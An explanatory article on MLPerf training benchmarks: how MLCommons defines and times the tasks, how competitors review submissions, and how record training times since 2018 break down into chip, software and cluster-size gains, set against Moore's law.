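# AI hardware benchmarks and the growing computing demands of AI models

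## What does MLPerf measure, and how is a result produced?

MLPerf is a family of standard tests that measure how fast computers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, manages the tests and publishes the results in dated rounds. In the training suite, MLPerf Training, the score is the number of minutes a computer system needs to train a given model to a set level of quality. Chip makers, server companies and cloud providers run the tests on their own machines and submit the results, and competitors inspect each other's entries before publication. The first training results came out in December 2018, and the latest, from round v6.1, came out in November 2026. A separate suite, MLPerf Inference, times trained models as they answer requests under several patterns of demand.

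### Models, chips and arithmetic

The models in these tests are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In training, the computer feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this many times. Inference means using the trained model, whose parameters no longer change. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word.

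One multiplication or addition of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is a unit of work, as a kilometre is a unit of distance. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, is a speed. A common rule of thumb gives the work that goes into training a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 FLOP more. The rule gives an estimate because it ignores some smaller items, such as the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text.

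The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A dense model uses all of them, while in a mixture-of-experts model a router sends each token to only a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek V3, which MLCommons (2026) added to the training suite in June 2026, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. For a model of this shape trained on 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need about 18 times as much computation for the same text.

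No single chip can do that much work in a useful time. A processor that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 70 years for the 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand of them sharing the work perfectly would need about 26 days. Developers therefore connect many accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, into a cluster. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), of which Nvidia's are the best known. Google's TPU is another kind of accelerator. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) describes two layers of wiring in Nvidia's clusters. Very fast links let the chips inside one system act as a single machine, and a network connects those systems across the data centre.

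Chips never share work perfectly, because they have to exchange results and wait for one another. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up from adding chips divided by the speed-up that perfect sharing would give. In Koparkar's example, increasing the number of chips from 256 to 1,024 cut Nvidia's time on the DeepSeek V3 test from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of about 97%.

A chip's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. With 4 bits instead of 16, a chip can move and multiply more numbers per second, but it rounds each one more coarsely. AMD advertises up to 20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 4 bits for its MI350 series. Specification sheets list peak speeds like this one, but not utilisation, the share of the peak that a real workload achieves.

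### Why the score is a time and not a speed

The engineers and academics who set up MLPerf in 2018 thought it would be misleading to rank training systems by operations per second or by throughput, the number of images or tokens they process per second. Several early benchmarks had done something similar. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), the founding paper of the training suite, explains why they thought so.

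Mattson and colleagues mainly argue that a change that makes each training step faster can also make the model learn less from each step. The clearest example is batch size, the number of examples processed per step. Engineers increase it to keep a large cluster busy, but the model's parameters are then adjusted less often and by larger amounts. ResNet-50, an image classifier in the first MLPerf round, needed about 64 passes through its training images to reach the target accuracy with batches of some 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000, it could need more than 80 passes, which Mattson and colleagues put at 30% more computation. A system that used the larger batch to process images 30% faster would finish no sooner, but a throughput test would show a clear improvement. The server maker Dell Technologies gives the same reason for MLPerf's choice of score, saying that submitters can easily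 inflate throughput by increasing the batch size but would find it harder to fake convergence, the point at which the model reaches its target.

Numerical precision can mislead in a similar way, but its effect on accuracy takes longer to appear. Mattson and colleagues note that the error curves of a high-precision and a low-precision run may separate only after tens of passes through the data, and that some number formats never reach the accuracy of full precision. A short speed test would miss these problems. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) makes the general point that processing data faster can change how many updates a model needs, or stop it from reaching the same quality. DAWNBench was a Stanford competition and the first with many entrants to score time to a set accuracy. However, it let entrants change the model and the training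 method, so a fast time might come from a clever method and be a poor guide to the hardware.

MLPerf kept DAWNBench's score and added restrictions. Its founders also looked to the 1980s, when makers of servers and databases formed consortia to agree on common tests. Mattson and colleagues credit those tests with speeding up progress in both fields. MLPerf's founders wanted a benchmark that would allow fair comparison while leaving room for innovation, give reproducible results, be useful to both companies and researchers, help the field advance, and cost little enough for anyone to take part. Keeping costs low makes it harder to test realistic models, since the most commercially important ones are also the most expensive to train. MLPerf therefore uses a small number of tests and, for the larger models, times only part of the training.

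Two further difficulties shaped the rules. Training is partly random, with random starting parameters and a random order of examples, so the same machine with the same settings takes a different time on each run. Software also varies in ways that are easy to overlook. Mattson and colleagues give the example of gradient descent with momentum, a standard training method. Two popular software packages put the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in different places in the formula. The two versions diverge only when the learning rate changes during training, which is common. A fair test therefore has to state exactly what counts as the same computation.

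### From a fixed task to a measured time

A working group at MLCommons chooses the models, data and quality targets. Under MLPerf's submission rules as of May 2024, this process starts 28 weeks before the submission deadline, an advisory board must approve each new benchmark, and the code is frozen four weeks before the deadline. The first round had seven training benchmarks in five areas, according to AIwire (2018): image classification, object detection, translation, recommendation and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward, here applied to the game of Go). Round v6.1 also has seven, but uses none of the original models. NVIDIA (2026) lists the v6.1 benchmarks as follows.

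| Benchmark in v6.1 | Kind of model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mixture of experts | Initial training of a large language model |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Mixture of experts | Reinforcement learning after initial training |
| gpt-oss 20B | Mixture of experts | Initial training of a small language model |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Dense | Fine-tuning, the adaptation of a trained model |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | Initial training of a small language model |
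| FLUX.1 | Diffusion | Image generation |
| DLRMv4 | Recommender | Predicting what users will choose |

For each benchmark, MLCommons supplies a reference implementation, which includes working code for the model, a script that fetches the data, and another that trains the model until it reaches a quality target and prints the time taken. The code is meant to define the task. MLCommons warns in its *MLPerf Training Reference Implementations* that the code is not fully optimised and is no guide to the speed of any hardware. The quality target is a number on a standard scale. In most rounds that included ResNet-50, the model had to classify 75.9% of test images correctly. Llama 2 70B had to be fine-tuned until its prediction error on a set of government reports fell to 0.925.

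Mattson and colleagues set the targets close to the best known results for each model. Lower targets would have required less computing, but they would have made the times noisier, because accuracy fluctuates widely early in training (during roughly the first 30 passes through the data in their ResNet-50 runs). Lower targets would also have allowed shortcuts that hurt accuracy only late in a run.

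Benchmark times are useful for comparing machines but are a poor guide to how long a developer spends on a new model, because they don't measure training from scratch. NVIDIA's 1,024 newest chips finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes. By the estimate above, training a model of that shape on 10 trillion tokens would take a thousand chips 26 days at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and chips ten times as fast would still need two and a half days. The test can therefore only cover a small part of such a run. For gpt-oss 20B, MLCommons says it chose "a representative sliver of end-to-end training" to keep costs down.

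Submitters then adapt the task to their own hardware. They may rewrite the code in any software, use any number of chips, and choose their own precision, as long as the model and training procedure remain mathematically equivalent to the reference. In the v6.0 round of June 2026, submitters used several different recipes for 4-bit training, and the quality target was used to check whether each recipe had reduced accuracy too much. The rules are stricter about hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Submitters can change the batch size, because larger clusters need larger batches, along with the learning rate and a few related settings. For Llama 3.1 8B in the v5.1 round, AMD counted three settings as adjustable, namely batch size, learning rate and the length of the warm-up phase. These limits prevent a company with a huge budget for trial runs from winning by searching through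 thousands of combinations.

Under the founding paper's rules, timing starts when the system first accesses the training or validation data and stops when the model reaches its target on the validation data, which it has not trained on. Time spent starting up the cluster or doing a one-time conversion of the data into a convenient format beforehand does not count. Submitters may also exclude up to 20 minutes spent preparing the model's code for the machine, which is a large allowance next to a result of four minutes. Mattson and colleagues justify it on the grounds that preparation time is negligible in industrial training runs, which last far longer than the benchmark.

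Because of the randomness, one run is not enough. Mattson and colleagues required five runs for image tasks and ten for all others. MLPerf discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, so a ten-run result is the mean of eight times. Large models get fewer runs because each one is expensive. In the v3.0 round, according to Dell Technologies, the large language model needed only three, so its result was the middle time.

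Averaging does not remove all the noise. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* puts the remaining uncertainty at very roughly ±2.5% for image benchmarks and ±5% for the others, so a 3% lead on a language model may be noise. MLCommons also corrects for luck in how quickly a model learns. If a submission reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference code needs with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the time to the expected number of passes.

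### Review by competitors

On the submission deadline, each company uploads its code, a description of its hardware and software, and the log of every run. Submitters can then see everyone's results and code, but the public cannot. Under the 2024 rules, a fixed schedule of about four weeks follows.

In the first week, each submitter must review at least one other submission for breaches of the rules. Companies are paired by the number of results they handed in, so that large submitters review each other. An objection must cite the lines of code at issue and the rule they break. In the second week, a review committee, which includes a representative of every submitter, tries to settle the objections by "grudging consensus" (the rules' term) and votes if that fails. Each organisation has one vote. A non-submitting chair can break a tie, and if no eligible person is willing to, a random number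 generator decides. The committee may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%, provided the submitter fixes it by a later round.

In the third week, submitters correct problems in their entries. They may also "borrow" hyperparameters. If a rival reached the target sooner with better settings, a company can adopt those settings and resubmit, without otherwise changing its hardware or software. Submitters did this in both of the first two rounds, and it sometimes worked between different kinds of chip. Borrowing makes the final results a better comparison of machines because it removes some of the advantage of having guessed the settings well. MLCommons publishes all the results and code together in the fourth week. Members can still challenge a result after that, and the rules provide for an investigation if correcting the fault would lower its performance by more than 5%.

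Rivals have full access to the code and a reason to look for cheating, so these results get a stronger check than a company's own announcement does. However, the committee's deliberations are confidential. Submitters can also withdraw some or all of their results until late in the third week, after seeing everyone else's, so a disappointing result may never appear. Companies choose which benchmarks to enter, so interpreting the rankings depends partly on knowing who stayed away. The published times are best understood as what skilled engineers achieved on tests they chose to enter.

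### Divisions, categories and fair comparison

MLPerf labels every result with its division. In the closed division, submitters must use the reference model and an equivalent training procedure, so that differences in training time reflect the hardware, the software and the number of chips. The open division keeps the data and the quality measure but allows a different model or training method. Submitters can therefore try inventive approaches, but their results are not directly comparable, so claims about which machine is faster rely on closed-division results.

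A second label shows whether anyone else can get the machine. To count as Available, a system must have a price, public evidence that it is on offer, and at least one outside customer who has received or rented it. Its software must also be available and supported for general use, which discourages code written only to win the benchmark. Preview systems are close to release. Their makers must submit them again as Available in the next round or in the first one after 140 days, whichever is later. If they don't, or if the system performs worse the second time, MLPerf marks the earlier result invalid. If the second system has fewer chips than the first, MLPerf compares the two in chip-minutes, which are training time multiplied by the number of chips. Everything else, including prototypes and companies' internal machines, goes into the category Research, Development, or Internal.

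MLPerf does not combine the benchmarks into an overall score. Mattson and colleagues rejected such a score because any weighting would suit some users and not others, and because many submitters skip some of the tests. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, companies may compare a result only with others on the same benchmark from compatible versions, and must point out any difference in round, division, category or number of chips. They must also say when a result is unverified. For example, NVIDIA's account of v6.1 includes shorter times on three benchmarks from reruns with newer software, and labels them unverified.

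## How much faster has a fixed training task become since 2018?

MLPerf times are comparable only within one benchmark, and MLCommons replaces the benchmarks often, so measuring progress means following one task through the rounds in which it stayed the same. Five tasks are useful for this. ResNet-50 and BERT are small models from the early rounds, and GPT-3 175B, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 405B are larger language models from later ones. For most of them, the fastest time fell much more quickly than it would have if speed had doubled every two years. The gains were largest in the first rounds after a task entered the suite. Once a run took less than about half a minute, improvement slowed, and in one case it stopped.

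### Record times by round

ResNet-50 was in the suite from the first round until v4.1. BERT, which learns to fill in words hidden from a text, entered in v0.7 and left after v5.0. It had to get 72% of the hidden words right. GPT-3 175B, the suite's first test of a very large language model, has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT. Llama 3.1 405B replaced it in v5.0. The Llama 2 70B test covers only fine-tuning, which takes far less computation.

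The table gives the fastest times for these tasks. The v1.0 and v1.1 times are Nvidia's own best, and those for v1.0 were the records among commercially available systems. The V100, A100, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra are Nvidia chips, named here in order of release, with the Hopper generation falling between the A100 and Blackwell.

| Task | Round | Fastest time | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
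| ResNet-50 | v0.5, December 2018 | 6.3 min | 640 V100 |
| | v0.6, July 2019 | under 2 min | V100 cluster |
| | v0.7, July 2020 | under 0.5 min | 2,048 or 4,096 TPU v3 |
| | v1.0, June 2021 | 0.40 min | A100 cluster |
| | v1.1, December 2021 | 0.35 min | A100 cluster |
| BERT | v0.7, July 2020 | under 0.5 min | 2,048 or 4,096 TPU v3 |
| | v1.0, June 2021 | 0.32 min | A100 cluster |
| | v1.1, December 2021 | 0.23 min | 4,320 A100 |
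| GPT-3 175B | v3.1, November 2023 | 2.8 times faster than in v3.0 (June 2023) | Not compared |
| Llama 3.1 405B | v5.0, June 2025 | about 27 min (fastest Blackwell entry) | 2,496 Blackwell |
| | v5.1, November 2025 | 10 min | 5,120 Blackwell |
| | v6.0, June 2026 | 7.07 min | 8,192 Blackwell |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | v5.1, November 2025 | 0.40 min | 512 Blackwell Ultra |
| | v6.0, June 2026 | 0.4 min | 512 Blackwell Ultra |

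ResNet-50 has the longest series of results. Google Cloud reported the starting time of 6.3 minutes, on V100 chips, and compared it with 11.3 minutes on its own TPU v2 cluster. By the next round, according to NVIDIA, a large cluster of V100s needed less than two minutes. insideHPC (2019) reported that v0.6 raised the accuracy target to 75.9%, which made the task slightly harder, so the speed-up since 2018 is a little larger than the change in times.

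In July 2020, Google's TPU v3 clusters trained ResNet-50, BERT and two other models in under 30 seconds each. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, responded, "We need bigger benchmarks" (Synced, 2020). Nvidia's best ResNet-50 time was 24 seconds in the next round, according to NVIDIA, and 21 seconds in the round after that. The fastest time in the table therefore fell by a factor of more than 12 in the first 19 months, but by a factor of at most 1.4 in the next 16.

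For BERT, the speedup depends on whose results one follows. Nvidia's time in v1.1 was 0.23 minutes, or 14 seconds. Nvidia calculates that this was 4.1 times as fast as its v0.7 entry, which must have taken nearly a minute. But Google finished the task in under 30 seconds in v0.7, so the best time across both companies improved by a factor of 2.2 at most. BINUS's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022), an Indonesian university's repost of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, is the source for the chip count of the 14-second run.

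The GPT-3 benchmark improved fastest, but over the shortest period. VentureBeat quotes David Kanter, the executive director of MLCommons, calling it "by far and away the most computationally demanding of our benchmarks" when it entered the suite in June 2023. Five months later, the best result was 2.8 times as fast. Kanter told VentureBeat that he did not know whether that pace would continue. He was right to be cautious, because companies had had little time to prepare large systems and tune their software for the first round, and the gains from catching up could not be repeated.

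The Llama 3.1 405B series shows a similar slowdown. NVIDIA says its 10-minute run in v5.1 was 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell entry of the previous round, so that earlier entry took about 27 minutes. Seven months later, in v6.0, NVIDIA reported a time of 7.07 minutes, a further 1.4-fold speedup. v6.1 does not include this model.

These periods vary in length, so comparing them requires a yearly rate:

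yearly rate = (old time ÷ new time)^(1 ÷ years between them)

Systems became 18 times as fast at training ResNet-50 over three years (6.3 ÷ 0.35), an average of about 2.6 times as fast each year (the cube root of 18). The last column of the next table shows the speedup that doubling every two years would have produced over the same period.

| Task | Period | Total speed-up | Yearly rate | With a doubling every two years |
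|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3 years | 18× | 2.6× | 2.8× |
| BERT, both companies | 16 months | at most 2.2× | at most 1.8× | 1.6× |
| BERT, Nvidia only | 16 months | 4.1× | 2.9× | 1.6× |
| GPT-3 175B | 5 months | 2.8× | about 12× | 1.2× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 year | 3.8× | 3.8× | 1.4× |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 7 months | none | none | 1.2× |

The twelvefold yearly rate for GPT-3 is arithmetically correct but unreliable as a trend, because it assumes that a five-month jump would repeat more than twice in a year. The ResNet-50 rate is more reliable because it covers five rounds, although it too includes the early jump.

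### Comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a factor of about 1.41 a year. Engineers often use it as a yardstick for computing progress in general.

IEEE Spectrum made the comparison in two widely reposted articles. In the first, from 2021, Kanter said that gains in AI training since MLPerf began had "managed to dramatically outstrip Moore's Law". According to the BINUS repost, denser transistors alone would have slightly more than doubled performance between the early benchmarks and those of June 2021, but the actual speed-up was 6.8-fold to 11-fold. If the starting point was the first round, in December 2018, this is a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 a year, close to the figure for ResNet-50 above. In the following round, the best results were up to 2.3 times as fast as six months earlier, according to insideHPC's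 *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Training v1.1 AI Benchmarks* (2021).

The second article, "We're Training AI Twice as Fast This Year as Last", appeared in mid-2022. Eponymous Pickle's *We are Training Much Faster Now* (2022), a blog post that reproduces the article's opening, says that systems could train models nearly twice as quickly as a year before. The article attributes most of that gain to software and the design of whole systems, although new processors from Graphcore and Intel's subsidiary Habana Labs also appeared that year.

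A year later, Kanter gave VentureBeat a larger figure of 30-fold to 50-fold for the total gain since 2018, which he called "about 10X faster than Moore's Law". Doubling every two years would give a factor of 4.8 over the four and a half years from December 2018 to June 2023. The measured gain was therefore about six to ten times as large, and Kanter's "10X" matches the top of that range. The yearly rates are much closer, at 2.1 to 2.4 times per year against 1.41 for Moore's law. Because this difference compounds, "10X faster" could easily give the wrong impression of the yearly pace.

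Kanter also said that results had improved by between 5% and 54% over the latest year. Moore's law would give 41%, so some benchmarks were behind it that year and the best was only modestly ahead. As with the ResNet-50 series, the slowdown on older tasks was not visible in the long-run average.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that Moore's law describes a single chip, whereas an MLPerf record belongs to a whole cluster, which a company can make faster by buying more chips. Bown, summarising the 2022 article, also notes that transistor counts do not translate directly into speed, because memory, data transfer and software matter too. Measuring progress per chip instead of per cluster can reverse the conclusion. Between v0.7 and v1.1, Nvidia's best ResNet-50 time at full scale improved 2.2-fold, compared with the 1.6-fold that Moore's law would give for those 16 months, but its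 result per chip improved only 1.4-fold.

So the IEEE Spectrum headlines were correct about how long companies with the largest systems had to wait for a training run, but they were not evidence that chips had begun to improve faster than Moore's law.

### Why very short tasks stop improving

The record for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B was 0.40 minutes in November 2025 and 0.4 minutes in June 2026, on 512 Blackwell Ultra chips both times. Rounding could hide a change of several percent, but not a large one. A shortage of chips probably does not explain this, since another entry in the June round used 8,192 of the same chips to train DeepSeek-V3. The best time for DLRM-dcnv2, a recommendation model, also changed little, falling from 0.71 to 0.67 minutes on 64 chips. That 6% gain is close to the test's noise, which MLCommons puts at roughly 5% either way.

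One cause is that some parts of a run take the same time however many chips share the work. A simple model of the total time on n chips is:

T(n) = F + W ÷ n

Here F is the fixed time and W is the work that the chips can divide among themselves. If 8 seconds of a 24-second run are fixed, doubling the number of chips cuts the other 16 seconds to 8. The run then takes 16 seconds, which is only 1.5 times as fast. With unlimited chips, it would still take 8 seconds. In a one-hour run, the same 8 fixed seconds would hardly matter. This is a version of Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing about the limits of dividing up work.

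MLPerf's timing rules exclude cluster start-up and make an allowance for code preparation, but other overheads remain that were hardly worth reducing when training took hours. During a ResNet-50 run, for instance, the system must stop every few passes through the data to check the model's accuracy. Google's usual software ran these checks on a small, separate group of chips, which would have held up a cluster of thousands, so its engineers spread the checks across all the chips. To reach its record scale in 2020, Google Cloud also needed faster ways to launch the program and distribute the model's starting parameters.

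Some tasks inherently have a large fixed part. Nvidia did not enter the test based on the game of Go in the first round, because a significant share of the work ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), which limited how much adding GPUs could help. Nvidia did enter it later, and the v1.0 results support this explanation. Nvidia's best system finished ResNet-50 about 550 times as fast as the company's estimate for a single chip, but the Go test only about 140 times as fast. The Go test took 15.5 minutes, while ResNet-50 took 24 seconds.

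Batch size sets another limit. Usually, each chip processes a share of the batch, and then the chips combine their results and update the model once. Adding chips therefore requires either a larger batch or smaller shares.

Larger batches need more passes through the data, which reduces the benefit of adding chips. In the ResNet-50 figures from Mattson and colleagues, training takes 64 passes with batches of 4,000 images and 80 passes with batches of 16,000. The training set has about 1.28 million images, so the larger batches cut the number of steps from about 20,500 to 6,400. If four times as many chips handle the larger batches, each step takes about as long as before, and training finishes 3.2 times as fast instead of four times. The actual speedup would be smaller, because this estimate leaves out the extra time that more chips spend exchanging results. At still larger batch sizes, the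 number of passes keeps rising, and eventually the model may not reach the target at all.

Smaller shares leave chips waiting for data from one another. If 4,096 chips split a batch of 16,000 images, each chip gets about four and finishes its arithmetic almost immediately. Engineers can then divide the model itself among several chips, as Google did for its 2020 records, but those chips have to communicate even more often. For Llama 2 70B, Nvidia instead gained speed by fitting the whole model in the larger memory of each Blackwell Ultra chip, which removed the communication between parts of the model.

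Chips are still improving on the task even though the record has stalled. In v6.1, NVIDIA compared its newest system, Vera Rubin, with Blackwell Ultra on Llama 2 70B at a scale of 72 chips, where fixed overhead matters less. Each Vera Rubin chip did 1.5 times as much work as a Blackwell Ultra chip.

### Why record times do not measure chip progress

The best time can also get worse from one round to the next. Training the image generator FLUX.1 took 12.5 minutes in v5.1 and 17.1 minutes in v6.0. The later run was slower because it used fewer chips, 512 of the newer Blackwell Ultra compared with 1,152 Blackwell chips in v5.1, but it took about 40% fewer chip-minutes. Changes in chip-minutes were mixed for the other tasks in both rounds.

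| Task | Best in v5.1 | Chip-minutes | Best in v6.0 | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 12.5 min on 1,152 chips | 14,400 | 17.1 min on 512 chips | 8,800 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min on 5,120 chips | 51,200 | 7.07 min on 8,192 chips | 57,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min on 512 chips | 2,700 | 4.46 min on 1,024 chips | 4,600 |
| DLRM-dcnv2 | 0.71 min on 64 chips | 45 | 0.67 min on 64 chips | 43 |

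For both Llama 3.1 models, the record time fell but total chip time rose. The 405B run used 60% more chips to finish 1.4 times as fast, so it needed about 13% more chip time. The faster 8B run used an older chip, Blackwell instead of Blackwell Ultra, but twice as many of them. Chip-minutes are also an imperfect measure of chip performance, because large clusters share work less efficiently than small ones. Some of the saving on FLUX.1 must come from using a smaller cluster.

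Record times alone therefore do not measure chip progress. They depend on the chip, the number of chips, the software and how much hardware a company was willing to dedicate to a benchmark. The history of MLPerf has several cases in which the record and the better chip were in different places:

- In spring 2017, a server with eight V100 chips needed eight hours to train ResNet-50. Two years later, Nvidia's cluster of V100s did it in under two minutes, more than 240 times as fast, with no new chip at all.
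- In v0.7, Google set records in six of the eight benchmarks with its TPU v3 supercomputer of 4,096 chips. Nvidia's A100 had the fastest result per chip on all eight.
- In v6.1, the fastest DeepSeek-V3 run used 10,240 Blackwell Ultra chips. Vera Rubin was twice as fast on that task with 1,024 chips of each kind, but Koparkar describes no Vera Rubin run at the larger scale.

Comparisons between manufacturers have the same weakness, because ranking them by time mostly reflects the size of their systems. In Nvidia's list of v2.0 results, the fastest BERT entries from Nvidia and Google each used 4,096 chips, while Graphcore's used 256 and Habana's used eight.

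Stanford DAWN, the group behind the earlier DAWNBench competition, instead ranked the v0.7 entries by the cost of reaching the target accuracy, using hourly prices of $1.25 for a TPU v3 and $6 for an A100. By this measure, using four times as many chips to finish twice as fast doubles the cost. But the ranking depends on what cloud companies choose to charge, and the group assumed the A100 price because Google's public cloud did not yet offer that chip.

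## How much of the training speed-up comes from better chips?

In MLPerf's largest training tests, most of the recent fall in record times came from larger clusters, with smaller contributions from software and less precise number formats. Training on the Llama 3.1 405B test became 3.8 times faster between June 2025 and June 2026, but newer chips contributed nothing to this, because both runs used Nvidia's Blackwell chip and the second used 3.3 times as many. New generations of chip do speed up training when the number of chips stays the same, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 in the latest round. But the largest runs have used older chips, probably because companies have far more of them installed.

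### Splitting a speed-up into its factors

The speed-up between two results on the same benchmark is a product:

speed-up = gain per chip × growth in chip count × scaling efficiency

The gain per chip is how much faster the new system would be than the old one if both had the same number of chips. It combines improvements in silicon (here including the chip's memory and links), numerical precision and software.

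Separating the first factor from the last requires two results with about the same number of chips. Nvidia's entries for Llama 3.1 405B happen to include such a pair. The best Blackwell entry in v5.0 used 2,496 chips. In v5.1, NVIDIA entered one run on 2,560 chips, which took 18.79 minutes, and another on 5,120, which took 10 minutes. Nvidia compares the first two and finds a gain per chip of 42%. Going from 2,560 to 5,120 chips then made training 1.88 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 94%. The factors multiply to the full speed-up between the rounds:

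1.42 × 2.05 × 0.94 ≈ 2.7

The 42% did not come from better chips either. Nvidia attributes it to 4-bit training, which it first used in MLPerf in v5.1, and to general software improvements.

The next round has no such pair, but chip-minutes still give the product of the two unknown factors:

gain per chip × scaling efficiency = old chip-minutes ÷ new chip-minutes

For the v5.1 and v6.0 records, the product is 0.88, which corresponds to the 13% rise in chip time noted earlier. If software improved at all in the seven months between them, scaling efficiency must have been below 88%.

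| Round | Chips used for Llama 3.1 405B | Time | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0 | 2,496 Blackwell | about 27 min | about 67,000 |
| v5.1 | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.79 min | 48,100 |
| v5.1 | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 min | 51,200 |
| v6.0 | 8,192 Blackwell | 7.07 min | 57,900 |
| v6.0 | 4,096 Blackwell Ultra | 9.77 min | 40,000 |

The last row comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion*, which collects statements from the companies that submitted results. CoreWeave's run took longer than the record but needed 31% less chip time. It also slightly beat the previous round's record with 1,024 fewer chips. A customer who rents hardware by the hour would care more about this result than the record.

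### Diminishing returns from larger clusters

The DeepSeek-V3 results are more detailed because CoreWeave ran it on three sizes of cluster in the same round. CoreWeave set the v6.0 record of 2.02 minutes with 8,192 Blackwell Ultra chips. Nvidia also ran it on 8,192 chips in that round, but with the older Blackwell chips.

| Round | Chips used for DeepSeek-V3 | Time | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
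| v6.0 | 2,048 Blackwell Ultra | 5.54 min | 11,300 |
| v6.0 | 4,096 Blackwell Ultra | 3.09 min | 12,700 |
| v6.0 | 8,192 Blackwell Ultra | 2.02 min | 16,500 |
| v6.1 | 1,024 Blackwell Ultra | 8.03 min | 8,200 |
| v6.1 | 1,024 Vera Rubin | 4.14 min | 4,200 |

With four times as many chips, CoreWeave trained the model 2.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 69%. The first doubling had an efficiency of 90% and the second 76%, so CoreWeave's description of its scaling as "near-linear" is fair only for the first. Cisco reports an efficiency of 76% to 80% when it doubled the number of chips in its own, older clusters.

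Comparing the 8,192-chip run with Nvidia's 1,024-chip run from v6.1 gives a worse figure. Eight times the chips produced about four times the speed, or 50% efficiency. However, the smaller run came five months later, from a different company and probably with better software. The simple model from the previous section, with a fixed time F and divisible work W, helps to estimate how much this matters. CoreWeave's smallest and largest runs fit:

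T(n) ≈ 0.85 + 9,600 ÷ n minutes

This fit predicts 3.2 minutes for 4,096 chips, close to the actual 3.09. For 1,024 chips it predicts about 10.2 minutes, so the v6.1 entry was about 1.3 times as fast as CoreWeave's setup would have been in June. Without that difference, the efficiency from 1,024 to 8,192 chips would be about 63%. The fit also implies that about 50 seconds of CoreWeave's two-minute run would not shrink with more chips. These are rough estimates because the fit is based on very few data points.

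Nvidia's fastest DeepSeek-V3 run in v6.1 used 10,240 Blackwell Ultra chips. Even with perfect scaling from the 1,024-chip result, it would have needed about 8,200 chip-minutes, about twice as many as Vera Rubin needed. Koparkar reports that Microsoft Azure also ran the test on 10,240 chips, using the older Blackwell type.

Small models lose efficiency sooner as chips are added. For gpt-oss 20B in v6.0, the cloud company Lambda needed 96.46 minutes with eight Blackwell chips, CoreWeave needed 26.98 minutes with 64, and the record was 7.43 minutes with 512 Blackwell Ultra chips. The record run used 64 times as many chips as Lambda's but was only 13 times as fast, even though its chips were newer, so it used almost five times as much total chip time.

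### The cost of communication

When chips with identical copies of the model share a batch, they have to add up their changes to the parameters at every step. With a batch of B examples on n chips, a step takes roughly:

step time ≈ a × B ÷ n + c

Here, a is the time one chip needs per example and c is the time for the exchange. Adding chips shrinks the first term but not the second, because the amount of data each chip sends hardly depends on the number of chips.

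The second term can be large. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the changes take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. With a common method of adding them up, each chip sends about twice that amount per step, which takes about 0.64 seconds over a network link of 400 gigabits per second, the speed Cisco used in v6.0. Links inside a rack are much faster. According to NVIDIA, those in a Vera Rubin rack carry 3.6 terabytes per second for each chip, so the exchange would take hundredths of a second. The exchange time therefore becomes a problem when a job spreads over many racks and has to use the slower network links.

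Mixture-of-experts models create more traffic. The experts sit on different chips, so the system has to send each token to its experts and bring the results back, layer after layer. This traffic comes in bursts, and many chips may send tokens to a popular expert at once. NVIDIA describes network equipment that spreads the data over all available paths and slows the senders before a queue overflows.

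Engineers can also have the chips calculate on one part of the batch while the tokens from another part are being exchanged. In v6.0, NVIDIA improved this overlap so that almost none of the expert traffic delayed the calculation for most of the DeepSeek-V3 run, which increased speed by 8%. Overlap works only when each chip has enough calculation to last through the exchange, and each chip has less to calculate as the cluster grows.

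### Why larger batches need more data

Increasing the batch size along with the number of chips keeps each chip as busy as before, but the model then needs more data to reach the same quality.

Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Once the estimate is fairly accurate, extra examples add little. The model still can't take a much larger step, since the best direction changes as the parameters move. A common approximation is:

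data needed ≈ D × (1 + B ÷ B*)

D is the amount of data needed with very small batches, and B* is the batch size at which that amount doubles. Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps when the batch is well below B*, but saves almost no steps and nearly doubles the data needed when it is well above B*. The ResNet-50 figures from MLPerf's founders would put B* at about 44,000 images, although two data points are too few to test the formula.

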